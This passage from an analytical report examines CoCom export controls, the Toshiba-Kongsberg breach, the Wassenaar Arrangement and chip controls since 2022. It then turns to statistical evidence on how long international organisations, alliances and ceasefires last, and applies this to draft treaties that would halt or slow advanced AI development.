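The item counts are only a rough guide to how strict the controls were, because one item could cover a single machine or a whole class of machines. By the 1970s, most changes made at a review updated technical descriptions to keep up with new products.

Computers were the hardest category to keep up to date. Members reviewed the lists every three or four years, and they argued for ten years over which computers to deny the Soviet military. If computing power at a given price doubles every two years, a machine exactly at the limit when members set it will have a quarter of the power of a new machine at the same price after four years, and about 3 per cent after ten. Members settled the dispute in the mid-1980s by removing the less powerful computers from the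 list. They also added software and equipment for making semiconductors.

A panel of American experts examined these procedures in the National Academies' 1987 report *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The panel supported requiring unanimity to add items but not to remove them. If removal required unanimity, one government could keep an obsolete ban in place, and others that no longer believed in it might enforce it carelessly. The panel suggested that some items lapse automatically at the next review unless members agreed to keep them.

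### Permission to sell

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek an exception from CoCom. Representatives met every week to consider these requests, and any member could block a sale by objecting. The rules gave members 18 days to decide, with extensions, but the United States often took much longer because several of its departments had to agree.

CoCom's members approved nearly all the requests they considered. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. Rejections were rare partly because governments chose what to submit. Britain, for example, discussed its proposed sale of Harrier jets to China directly with other governments instead of taking it to CoCom.

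A government could also override a refusal by declaring that its national interest required the sale. A State Department official said governments had done this only about 12 times in 30 years.

The United States wanted the strictest controls but also asked for more exceptions than any other member, mainly because its companies led the world in computers. This made its allies suspicious, and many Europeans believed that Washington used the controls to help its own exporters. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. A French company won the contract, and Carter reversed his decision in April 1979. The 1987 panel looked for evidence that Washington had used the exceptions procedure to help American exporters and found none.

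After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its allies to stop granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

By then, one of the most damaging known breaches of the controls was under way. The Soviet Union had learned from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, that American forces could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. It needed machine tools that could cut smoother blades. In 1980 a Soviet trading organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba.

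In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply the Soviet Union with four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), CoCom members were barred from selling the Soviet bloc any machine tool that moved along three or more independent axes, and these machines moved along nine.

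Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler, two-axis machine for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for the simpler machine. Both companies received licences, and the equipment went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install it. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more five-axis propeller-making machines for $10.7 million and described them as drilling machines.

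Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager tried to blackmail the companies, failed, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. The case became public in the spring of 1987.

CoCom had no power to punish anyone, so each government punished its own companies. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned, although Toshiba said it had known nothing of the sales. Lawyers hired by Toshiba later concluded that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised the sales, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

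In March 1988, a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the sale of the machines. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale itself had passed. The same year, the US Congress barred federal agencies from buying most Toshiba products for three years.

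The scandal led to stricter national enforcement. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway, which had only six officials overseeing export licences, proposed to expand its licensing staff by about half and introduce random checks on companies.

The Toshiba and Kongsberg violations were not unusual. The Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian police found French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 sophisticated milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Members had been cheating on the embargo, or failing to stop their companies from cheating, for a decade before most of the violations came to light.

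### How much the controls delayed

One way to estimate a control's effect is by what the target gained when the control failed. A Pentagon official calculated that the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion in new anti-submarine technology. If that estimate was right, the ban on these machines had been holding back an important part of the Soviet navy.

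Estimates of the damage to the US Navy are very uncertain, ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London. Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that Toshiba claimed the Soviet Union already had French submarine equipment, though the company had an obvious reason to play down the harm. The timing also suggests that the machines only partly explain why Soviet submarines became quieter. Two of the machines were in place by December 1983, and the Soviet navy launched the first of its much quieter Akula submarines in July 1984. The machines might have cut its propeller, but engineers must have designed its hull and engines years earlier.

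In 1962 the United States tried to obstruct the Friendship oil pipeline by asking its NATO allies to stop selling large steel pipe to the Soviet bloc. It used NATO because it knew Britain would block the proposal in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan continued to supply pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production in response. Because important suppliers refused to take part, this case is weak evidence of what an embargo could achieve if they all observed it.

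The Soviet computer industry lagged further behind. Its RIAD computers, which went into production in the early 1970s, were copies of the IBM 360, announced in 1964. Wrubel cites a US government estimate that stolen Western technology benefited as many as 5,000 Soviet military research projects in the 1980s. Soviet agents would hardly have stolen so much if they could have bought it openly, so the controls were evidently an obstacle. But the theft also made the controls less effective, and nobody knows how much of the lag was due to the embargo and how much to central planning.

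European and Japanese officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that things would be different without CoCom, "but not much". They said they would still have restricted military technology, and that the Soviet Union had too few exports to pay for many more Western machines. One computer executive said that Soviet bureaucracy and the difficulty of installing machines in the provinces would have put him off building a computer in Sverdlovsk even if the law had allowed it.

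The officials who gave these opinions mostly wanted looser controls, just as the Pentagon wanted tighter ones. The controls probably delayed some military projects by several years, but the evidence does not show that they caused the Soviet Union's general lag in technology.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

In the spring of 1990, a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, a delegation from the National Academies visited Europe to ask what should happen to export controls. Most of the people it met agreed that the Soviet threat had diminished, but almost none wanted to abolish the controls completely. CoCom shortened its industrial list over the next two years.

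After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its successor states wanted Western technology, and Western governments wanted those states' reforms to succeed. CoCom's members closed it on 31 March 1994, after it had operated for 44 years and three months. They kept its remaining lists in their national laws while negotiating a replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and took over many of the same items.

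| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 7 at first, 17 at the end | 33 at first, later 42 |
| Russia's position | Main target, as part of the Soviet Union | Founding member |
| Purpose | Deny technology to communist countries | Prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and related technology anywhere |
| Who decides the lists | All members, unanimously | All members, unanimously |
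| Who decides on a sale | All members, for embargoed items | The exporting state alone |
| Legal obligation | None | None |

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tell one another about certain sales and refusals but cannot block another member's exports. European governments had accepted an American veto over their trade while they feared the Soviet Union, and they had little reason to do so once that fear was gone.

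The new arrangement has more members than CoCom had, but it requires less of them. As Downs and colleagues' argument about depth of cooperation implies, an agreement that lets each member decide its own sales can last a long time because it gives members little reason to leave.

Wassenaar kept CoCom's rule that changes to the control lists need unanimous agreement, and Russia is a member. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its vote to obstruct updates, according to Wasil and colleagues, and other members have had to coordinate new controls outside the arrangement. They cannot expel Russia, because there is no procedure for doing so and some members would object anyway. The unanimity rule has made it hard to add new technology to the lists, whereas under CoCom it made it hard to remove old technology.

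### Threat, leverage and procedure

CoCom lasted another 39 years after Western Europe's trade with the East overtook declining American aid in 1955, which suggests that aid was not what held it together. Aid probably helps explain why members accepted such long control lists in the early 1950s, although the Korean War was also a reason.

The shared threat better fits CoCom's whole history. Members expanded the control lists during the Korean War, shortened them afterward, tightened the rules after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and disbanded CoCom after the Soviet Union collapsed. Changes of government in member countries made less difference. France stayed in CoCom even after electing a Socialist president in 1981 who appointed Communist ministers.

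CoCom's procedures did make it easier for allies with a common enemy to stay together. A government could request an exception or, rarely, override a refusal, so it did not have to leave the organisation to make an important sale. Regular meetings also let suppliers learn what the others were selling. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the loss of this contact would be the most important consequence of abolishing CoCom. Even with these procedures, CoCom lasted only 27 months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

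### Controls on advanced chips since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced computer chips, which companies use to train AI systems, and of the machines that make them. It then sought its allies' agreement, which it needed because some of the most important machines come from the Dutch company ASML and several Japanese companies. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan's new controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, 11 months after the American rules.

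In CoCom's early years the United States could threaten to withhold aid, but its leverage now comes mainly from its technology. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American software or equipment. In December 2024 it extended the rule to more chip-making machines, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls. This exemption gives governments a reason to adopt matching rules without joining any organisation.

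The United States caused friction in CoCom by requiring foreign companies to get its permission before re-exporting some American goods. The 1987 panel thought such rules were ineffective, partly because other members could supply equally advanced technology. The United States now has a stronger position in chips, since few factories can make the most advanced ones without American tools, but it still depends on Dutch and Japanese machines.

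Without a common body, the allies have no vote on American exports. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the American company Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which exceeded the limits in the existing rules, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026 to allow these sales. Under CoCom, selling an embargoed item normally required every member's consent. Japan and the Netherlands, which had restricted their own companies at American request, had no formal way to object to the H200 sales.

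## How long alliances, treaties and organisations have lasted

CoCom operated for 44 years and the Washington naval treaty for less than 15, but a few cases cannot show how long such arrangements usually last. Political scientists have therefore compiled data on how long hundreds of international organisations, alliances and ceasefires lasted. Most of the organisations dealt with less dangerous matters than fleets or nuclear weapons. The oldest still operating, for example, regulates shipping on the Rhine. The organisations are therefore only a rough guide to security orders, but there are enough of them to test whether the risk of ending changes with age and which rules are associated with lasting longer.

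### Two fifths of organisations have ended

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. To count, an organisation needed at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ended. Of these, 61 were replaced by successors, 58 were dissolved by their members, 48 fell into disuse and 40 merged with another body. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, as the SALT I, START I and New START treaties did. How the other seven ended is unclear.

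The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and half of them ended within 20. But 343 others were still operating, so 23 years is a poor forecast for a new organisation. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, used a method that takes the survivors into account. For each age, it calculates the share of organisations reaching that age that survived the year, then multiplies these shares together to estimate the chance of lasting to a given age. In data that stop in 2014, an organisation founded in 2000 counts as surviving for 14 years, with no assumption about what happened afterwards. The median life in their sample of 150 organisations was about 65 years. That is probably a little high, because they deliberately included six prominent organisations that still exist, among them the United Nations and NATO.

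Estimates of how long organisations last also depend heavily on whether one that is replaced by a successor counts as having ended. A third study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, counts it as having survived.

| Study | Organisations | Ended without a successor | Replaced or merged | All endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 | 110 (20%), plus 7 unclear | 101 (18%) | 218 (39%) |
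| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 | 36 (24%) | 25 (17%) | 61 (41%) |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 532 | 130 (24%) | Not counted as endings | 130 (24%) |

In all three studies, roughly a fifth to a quarter of organisations ended without being replaced. The studies draw on much the same list, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Organisations that exist on paper

Some organisations stop working without closing. The commissions that governed the rivers Elbe and Oder never met again after Germany left them in 1936, but nobody formally dissolved them. Researchers usually count an organisation as ended after ten years without activity. That rule gets most cases right, but it fails for the Arab Maghreb Union, which stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012.

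In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray classed nearly two fifths of the economic organisations she studied as "zombies", meaning that they kept their name but did very little. If security organisations are at all similar, the survival figures overstate how long cooperation lasts. They can also understate it, since states may keep cooperating after an organisation closes, as CoCom's members did when they kept its lists in their national laws.

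### From a typical life to a yearly risk

Designers need to know how likely an agreement is to still exist at a given date. They can start from the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agreement that still exists will end within the next year.

Suppose half of all agreements of some type end within 15 years, which was the median for the US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear treaties. Suppose also that the hazard rate is the same every year. If s is the chance of surviving one year, then

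s^15 = 0.5, so s ≈ 0.955

and the hazard rate is about 4.5 per cent. (A common shortcut, which treats time as continuous, divides 0.693 by 15 and gives 4.6 per cent.) The chance of reaching 50 years is 0.955^50, or about 10 per cent.

| Median life | Hazard rate | Chance of reaching 50 years | Chance of reaching 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 4.5% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 31% | 10% |
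| 65 years | 1.1% | 59% | 34% |
| 99 years | 0.7% | 70% | 50% |
| 658 years | 0.1% | 95% | 90% |

The third row uses Debre and Dijkstra's median. The fourth uses the yearly rate at which organisations in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data ended without a successor. In the last row, a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century requires a hazard rate of about 0.1 per cent, roughly a fortieth of the rate in the first row and well below the rate for organisations in general.

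### If the risk falls with age

Assuming a constant hazard rate is convenient but may be wrong. If the rate is instead 6 per cent a year for the first ten years, 1.5 per cent for the next twenty and 0.5 per cent after that, half of these agreements still end within 15 years, but far more of the rest last a long time than under a constant rate.

| Age | Still in being if the risk is constant | Still in being if the risk falls |
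|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 50% | 50% |
| 30 years | 25% | 40% |
| 50 years | 10% | 36% |
| 100 years | 1% | 28% |

Two groups of agreements with the same median lifespan can therefore have very different chances of lasting a century, so the median alone is not enough to set a planning horizon.

The evidence on organisations gives some support to the idea that the risk of ending falls with age. Debre and Dijkstra found that this risk was highest in an organisation's first 20 to 30 years and levelled off at around 40, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that it levelled off at around 50. She warns that few organisations are old enough to support firm conclusions about very long lifespans. Of the 24 organisations that states founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

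*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), a follow-up article, argues that being young puts an organisation at most risk when world politics is unstable. Between 1939 and 1949, 55 per cent of organisations less than ten years old ended, about twice the overall rate. But the figures for other periods are less consistent. From 1989 to 1998, which the article also counts as unstable, 10 per cent of young organisations ended, compared with 18 per cent of all organisations.

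Even a clear fall in risk would not show that agreements grow stronger with age, because the average risk also falls when fragile agreements end and sturdy ones remain. Suppose half of all treaties have a constant 10 per cent risk of ending each year, and the other half a constant 1 per cent risk. The average risk starts at 5.5 per cent. After 20 years most of the fragile treaties have ended, and the average among those left is about 2.2 per cent. After 40 years it is 1.2 per cent.

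The two explanations have different implications for designing agreements. If institutions become stronger as officials gain experience and governments adapt to the rules, protecting a new agreement through its early years makes sense. If the decline only reflects sorting, protection just postpones the end of an agreement that never suited its members. Both probably happen, but these studies cannot show how much each contributes.

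### Size, purpose and staff

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model, each additional member is associated with about a 3 per cent lower risk of an organisation ending at any given time. However, the model uses the last recorded number of members, and organisations that survive longer have more time to recruit. Membership before a crisis is a better test. Organisations that survived the First World War had an average of 14 members in 1914, compared with seven for those that did not. Larger organisations may survive because they have more money, or because a crisis in one region leaves members elsewhere that still want their services.

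About 28 per cent of global organisations ended, compared with 41 per cent of regional ones. In the model, the risk of ending is about seven times as high for European organisations as for global ones, but this figure is hard to interpret because it assumes equally open membership, and most organisations open to every state are global.

Security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those that set standards for telegraphs or weights. Only two security organisations existed in 1914 and neither survived the First World War, while 17 of 19 technical ones did. Technical organisations that end often have successors because states still need common standards, but security organisations usually have none because the threat or alliance that produced them has gone. The general survival figures therefore probably overstate a security agreement's chances of lasting.

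A broad purpose can save an organisation when its main task disappears. Seven governments set up the Bank for International Settlements in 1930, chiefly to handle Germany's war reparations. The reparations stopped in 1932, but the bank's statute also tasked it with helping central banks work together. In 1944 the conference that founded the International Monetary Fund called for the bank's liquidation, but the bank had its own income and the support of European central bankers, and it still operates. In general, though, a broad purpose gave organisations little protection in the two periods Eilstrup-Sangiovanni examined closely, 1939–49 and roughly 1968–78.

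Debre and Dijkstra find that organisations with more than 50 staff were far less likely to end without a successor. The coefficients imply that the risk was 77 to 89 per cent lower, depending on the period. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that officials find compromises, look for new tasks and lobby governments when their organisation is in danger. Only four large organisations in the sample ended without a successor, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation.

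Missing data may explain some of this effect. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps concerned organisations that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra recorded an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff, so some failed organisations may appear small only because few records survive. Governments also pay for large staffs at organisations they value, so a large staff may be a sign of their support rather than a cause of survival. A small staff does not rule out a long life. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom, has 13 staff for 42 members.

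The same study found no benefit from flexible treaties, meaning those with features such as withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures or loosely worded mandates. This seems to contradict Koremenos's argument that flexible terms make cooperation more robust, but the study included only 36 endings, too few to settle the matter. The margin of error runs from a 60 per cent reduction in the risk of ending to more than a threefold increase, so the result does not rule out an effect.

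Voting rules had a clearer effect, but it changed with an organisation's age. Organisations that could decide by majority were at high risk of ending in their first years, but after about ten years they were less likely to end than those that needed consensus. One possible reason is that members need time to form stable coalitions, after which a majority can act despite a few objectors. Of the 60 organisations with majority voting, 12 ended, after an average of 15 years.

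### Wars and depressions

Organisations tend to end in clusters. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calculates that 25 per cent of existing organisations ended in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. The figure rose to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. An organisation has only about an even chance of surviving two decades like the 1940s, before counting any risk in calmer years. An average taken from a quiet period will therefore greatly overstate an organisation's chance of lasting a century.

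Debre and Dijkstra, however, found that neither war between members nor a shift in their relative power significantly raised the risk of an organisation ending. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compares periods in which the whole international system was unstable, while Debre and Dijkstra ask whether trouble among an organisation's own members predicted its end. Members can fight a limited war and keep their joint organisation, but a world war may leave nobody able to fund it or attend its meetings.

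The Rhine and Danube river commissions show what a change in power can do to similar institutions. Both came out of major peace settlements, in 1815 and 1856, and both could make binding rules for shipping. The Danube commission could also collect tolls and borrow money, which kept it going when the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 nearly bankrupted it. Germany renounced both commissions in 1936. After the Second World War, Western governments controlled the Rhine and its commission resumed work, but the Soviet Union controlled most of the Danube and refused to let the Western powers back in. The Danube commission's unusual powers had helped it through several crises in 83 years, but they could not save it once a hostile great power controlled the river.

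### When members leave

Governments have withdrawn from international organisations more than 400 times since 1913, and in 40 per cent of cases the state later rejoined. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found little reason to treat a single state's withdrawal as a sign that an organisation is collapsing, though commentators often do when the withdrawal is prominent. Of the 130 organisations that ended without a successor, only 12 had lost a member through withdrawal beforehand.

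An organisation's risk of ending was roughly three times as high when about a third of its members left as when few or none did. Turkey, Pakistan and Iran left the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance, in 1979, and it dissolved that year. In such cases, the withdrawals may be how the organisation ended rather than a separate cause.

The study also reports that organisations became less likely to end after the dominant state in their region left, possibly because the other members made reforms to win it back. The evidence is thin, because such departures occurred in only 39 yearly observations. None of those organisations ended in the same year, and two ended later. With so few cases, the model's estimate that the risk fell by almost 100 per cent should not be taken literally. Dominant states may also tend to belong to organisations that were more likely to last anyway.

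None of this is a reason to expect an agreement with very few parties to last. All the organisations in these studies started with at least three members, and many had dozens. One party's withdrawal was enough to end each of the ABM, INF and Washington naval treaties.

### Why alliances end early

Alliances resemble great-power orders more than most international organisations do. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni lists five multilateral alliances besides the Warsaw Pact that have ended. By her dates, they lasted between 6 and 57 years, with a median of 24. These dates are open to dispute. For example, she dates the end of ANZUS, the alliance of Australia, New Zealand and the United States, to 1984. The United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986, but the treaty is still in force between the United States and Australia, and Australia invoked it after the attacks of September 2001.

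In *Terminating Alliances* (2007), Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun examined why states break alliances before the agreed end, using bilateral alliances formed from 1816 to 1989. They separated alliances that a member broke from those that had run their term or achieved their purpose. States were more likely to break an alliance early after a change that made it less valuable to a member, such as a shift in that member's power, a change in its political institutions or a new alliance with an outsider.

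This supports the realist view that commitments weaken when circumstances change. But in a later study, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that domestic institutions affected whether a state with a motive to leave an alliance did so. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009) covers alliances between 1919 and 1989. Non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance when a new leader relied on different groups of supporters from their predecessor, but democracies were not.

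Spain fits this result, because its Socialists opposed NATO before they won office but then kept the country in it. American policy on nuclear treaties fits less well, because George W. Bush and Donald Trump each left a major treaty that earlier presidents had kept. However, both used the treaty's withdrawal clause, so neither exit was a violation. Democracies may be more reluctant to violate a treaty than to withdraw from it lawfully.

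### Ceasefires and the wars behind them

*Scraps of Paper?* (2003), by Virginia Page Fortna, is the best-known statistical attempt to separate the effect of rules from that of circumstances. Fortna measured how long peace lasted following each of 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1945. She scored the agreements for strength, giving credit for measures such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions to handle disputes.

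Former enemies who already expect peace may find it easier to agree on strong terms. To account for this, Fortna controlled for conditions that affect the chance of another war, including how decisively the last one ended, how deadly it was and how powerful the two sides were. Peace still lasted longer under stronger agreements.

Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen replied in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) that she had left out important parts of the explanation. In their theory, both sides learn from fighting what they could expect to gain by continuing. A war that stops once they agree on this can end on terms that neither has reason to overturn. If outside governments force an early halt, one side may still think it could do better by fighting. The same can happen after a war in which each side wins some battles and loses others, because they learn less from it.

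Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure broke down sooner, and that the course of the fighting also affected how long peace lasted. Once they included these factors, the evidence that strong agreements prolonged peace was much weaker. The Arab-Israeli war of 1948 illustrates their argument. The United Nations obtained a truce in June, both sides used it to rearm, and fighting resumed after four weeks.

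Fortna's test shows that the conditions she measured do not explain away the benefit of strong agreements, but other conditions might, and Werner and Yuen identified two plausible ones. Their test does not show that demilitarised zones or peacekeepers are useless. Outside governments that press for a ceasefire often also supply the peacekeepers, so the pressure may shorten peace while the peacekeepers lengthen it. Few of the 48 cases have one without the other, so the two effects are hard to separate.

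Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter extended the data to ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 in *Ensuring Peace* (2008) and found that peace lasted longer when the winner had replaced the loser's government. This is further evidence that the character of governments matters, though victors can seldom impose a new government on a great power.

### How unusual the peace since 1945 is

The long absence of war between great powers is often the main evidence that the order built after 1945 works. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested how surprising the postwar record would be if nothing had changed. He used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counted the deadliest quarter as large. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, about one every six years, and five from 1940 to 2003, about one every 13 years.

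Large wars are so rare that this apparently big improvement could have occurred by chance. A simplified version of Clauset's test starts from the average rate over the whole period, which was 24 large wars in 181 years. At that rate, the 64 years after 1939 would be expected to have eight or nine. If wars start at random, there is still about a 15 per cent chance of five or fewer. Clauset also found the postwar decades unremarkable when he used fuller models that allow for how deadly each war was.

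He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for at least another 100 to 140 years before it differed statistically from chance. The simplified version gives a similar answer. After another century at the postwar pace, there would have been about 13 large wars, compared with the 22 implied by the old average. A total that low would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

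Clauset's result means that the record is too short to confirm a fall in the risk of war, even a fairly large one. It does not show that the risk has stayed the same, and Clauset accepted that institutions or nuclear weapons may have affected it. The test also covers wars between any states, so it does not directly measure the risk of war between great powers.

In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård reached a more hopeful conclusion from nearly the same data. They modelled deaths in wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and found evidence of a change, most likely around 1950, after which wars tended to kill fewer people. This can be true even if the very largest wars, which a great-power order most needs to prevent, are as frequent as before. Both datasets end before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which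 would count as a large war by Clauset's measure.

### A handful of great-power orders

The definition of an international organisation in these studies excludes the Concert of Europe, the naval treaties and the US-Russian nuclear treaties. A hazard rate for great-power orders alone could be calculated, but from very few cases. The Concert lasted 38 years if it ended in 1853, the Washington naval treaty about 15, the Cold War order in Europe 44, CoCom 44, and US-Russian nuclear limits 53, ignoring the gaps between treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted 56 years so far. These add up to about 250 years, and five of the six have ended, which gives a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year and a median life of about 35 years.

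Five endings in 250 years give a median life of 35 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 107 years. The chance that a similar order reaches 50 years could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 72 per cent. Disputed dates make less difference. The median rises to 43 years if the Concert lasted until 1914, and falls to 30 if it ended in 1822.

These six are also the cases historians remember. They exclude attempts that failed early, such as the naval conference of 1927, so even the central estimate is probably too high. The endings are not independent either, because the collapse of Soviet power ended both the Cold War order and CoCom.

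## How long agreements on advanced AI are meant to last

No government has signed a treaty that caps the development of advanced AI, but researchers have drafted or outlined several. Drafters have to consider how long the danger will need governing and how long states are likely to keep an agreement. The first depends on how soon people learn to build very capable AI systems safely.

An agreement on advanced AI may well not last as long as it needs to. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, think a halt might have to last for decades. Their main concern in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. At the yearly risk of ending implied by the 15-year median lifespan of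 the US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear treaties, an agreement has about a 40 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. At the lower rate for the six great-power orders, the chance is about 67 per cent.

### What the drafts propose

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI system. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening or ending it. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

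The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would forbid training some systems that were already in public use when the draft was published. MIRI's *Summary* lists a separate limit of 10^23 for post-training, the further training of an already trained model. The draft also restricts research into better AI methods.

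| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Term | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | Unlimited |
| Review | At the end of the term | Every 3 years |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that endanger a state's supreme interests |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| Consequences of leaving | None specified | Loss of large groups of AI chips and of chip-making equipment |
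| Who can loosen the limits | The parties, by agreement | An executive council, at first only the United States and China, by consensus |

The two drafts differ partly because they are based on different worries. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields, and thinks a state with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. Scher and colleagues worry more about ending a halt too soon. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but say it might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. Under an agreement with no end date, leaders could still decide later that a shorter halt was acceptable.

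Other proposals aim for a certain duration but don't set out a full treaty with a fixed term. *A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, describes measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would use that time to build stable international institutions, and scientists would then work out how to keep powerful AI under human control. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the plan, has since argued for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

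In July 2026 six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed slowing AI development without halting it. One of them, Thomas Larsen, told an interviewer that it should take "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said they wanted AI development to slow down, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

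### Conditions for loosening the limits

Finke examined how eight earlier sets of agreements could end, including the NPT and the Washington naval treaty. Their texts covered what happens when a state wants to leave, but none included a test for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. The Warsaw Pact, which he did not examine, came closest, with a clause that would have ended it once a European security treaty took effect, but no such treaty ever did.

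He judges possible conditions by four standards, in order of importance: whether meeting the condition would show that the danger had fallen, how much freedom it leaves states, whether everyone could tell it had been met, and whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. His ratings are below.

| Condition for loosening | Tracks the danger | Leaves states free | Easy to verify | Precedent |
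|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

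A fixed end date is easy to check but isn't tied to the level of danger. Companies that expect the limits to lapse can also spend the last year or two preparing to race.

An absence of accidents and attacks is also weak evidence, because systems that are safe under the limits may not be safe without them. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. Finke's rating of "high" for verification seems generous here, since he also says it may be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm.

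Members of a single global AI project could proceed more slowly and cautiously without fearing a competitor. But the project would need cooperation that may be unprecedented. If the treaty named a state whose participation was essential, that state could also keep the limits in force by not joining.

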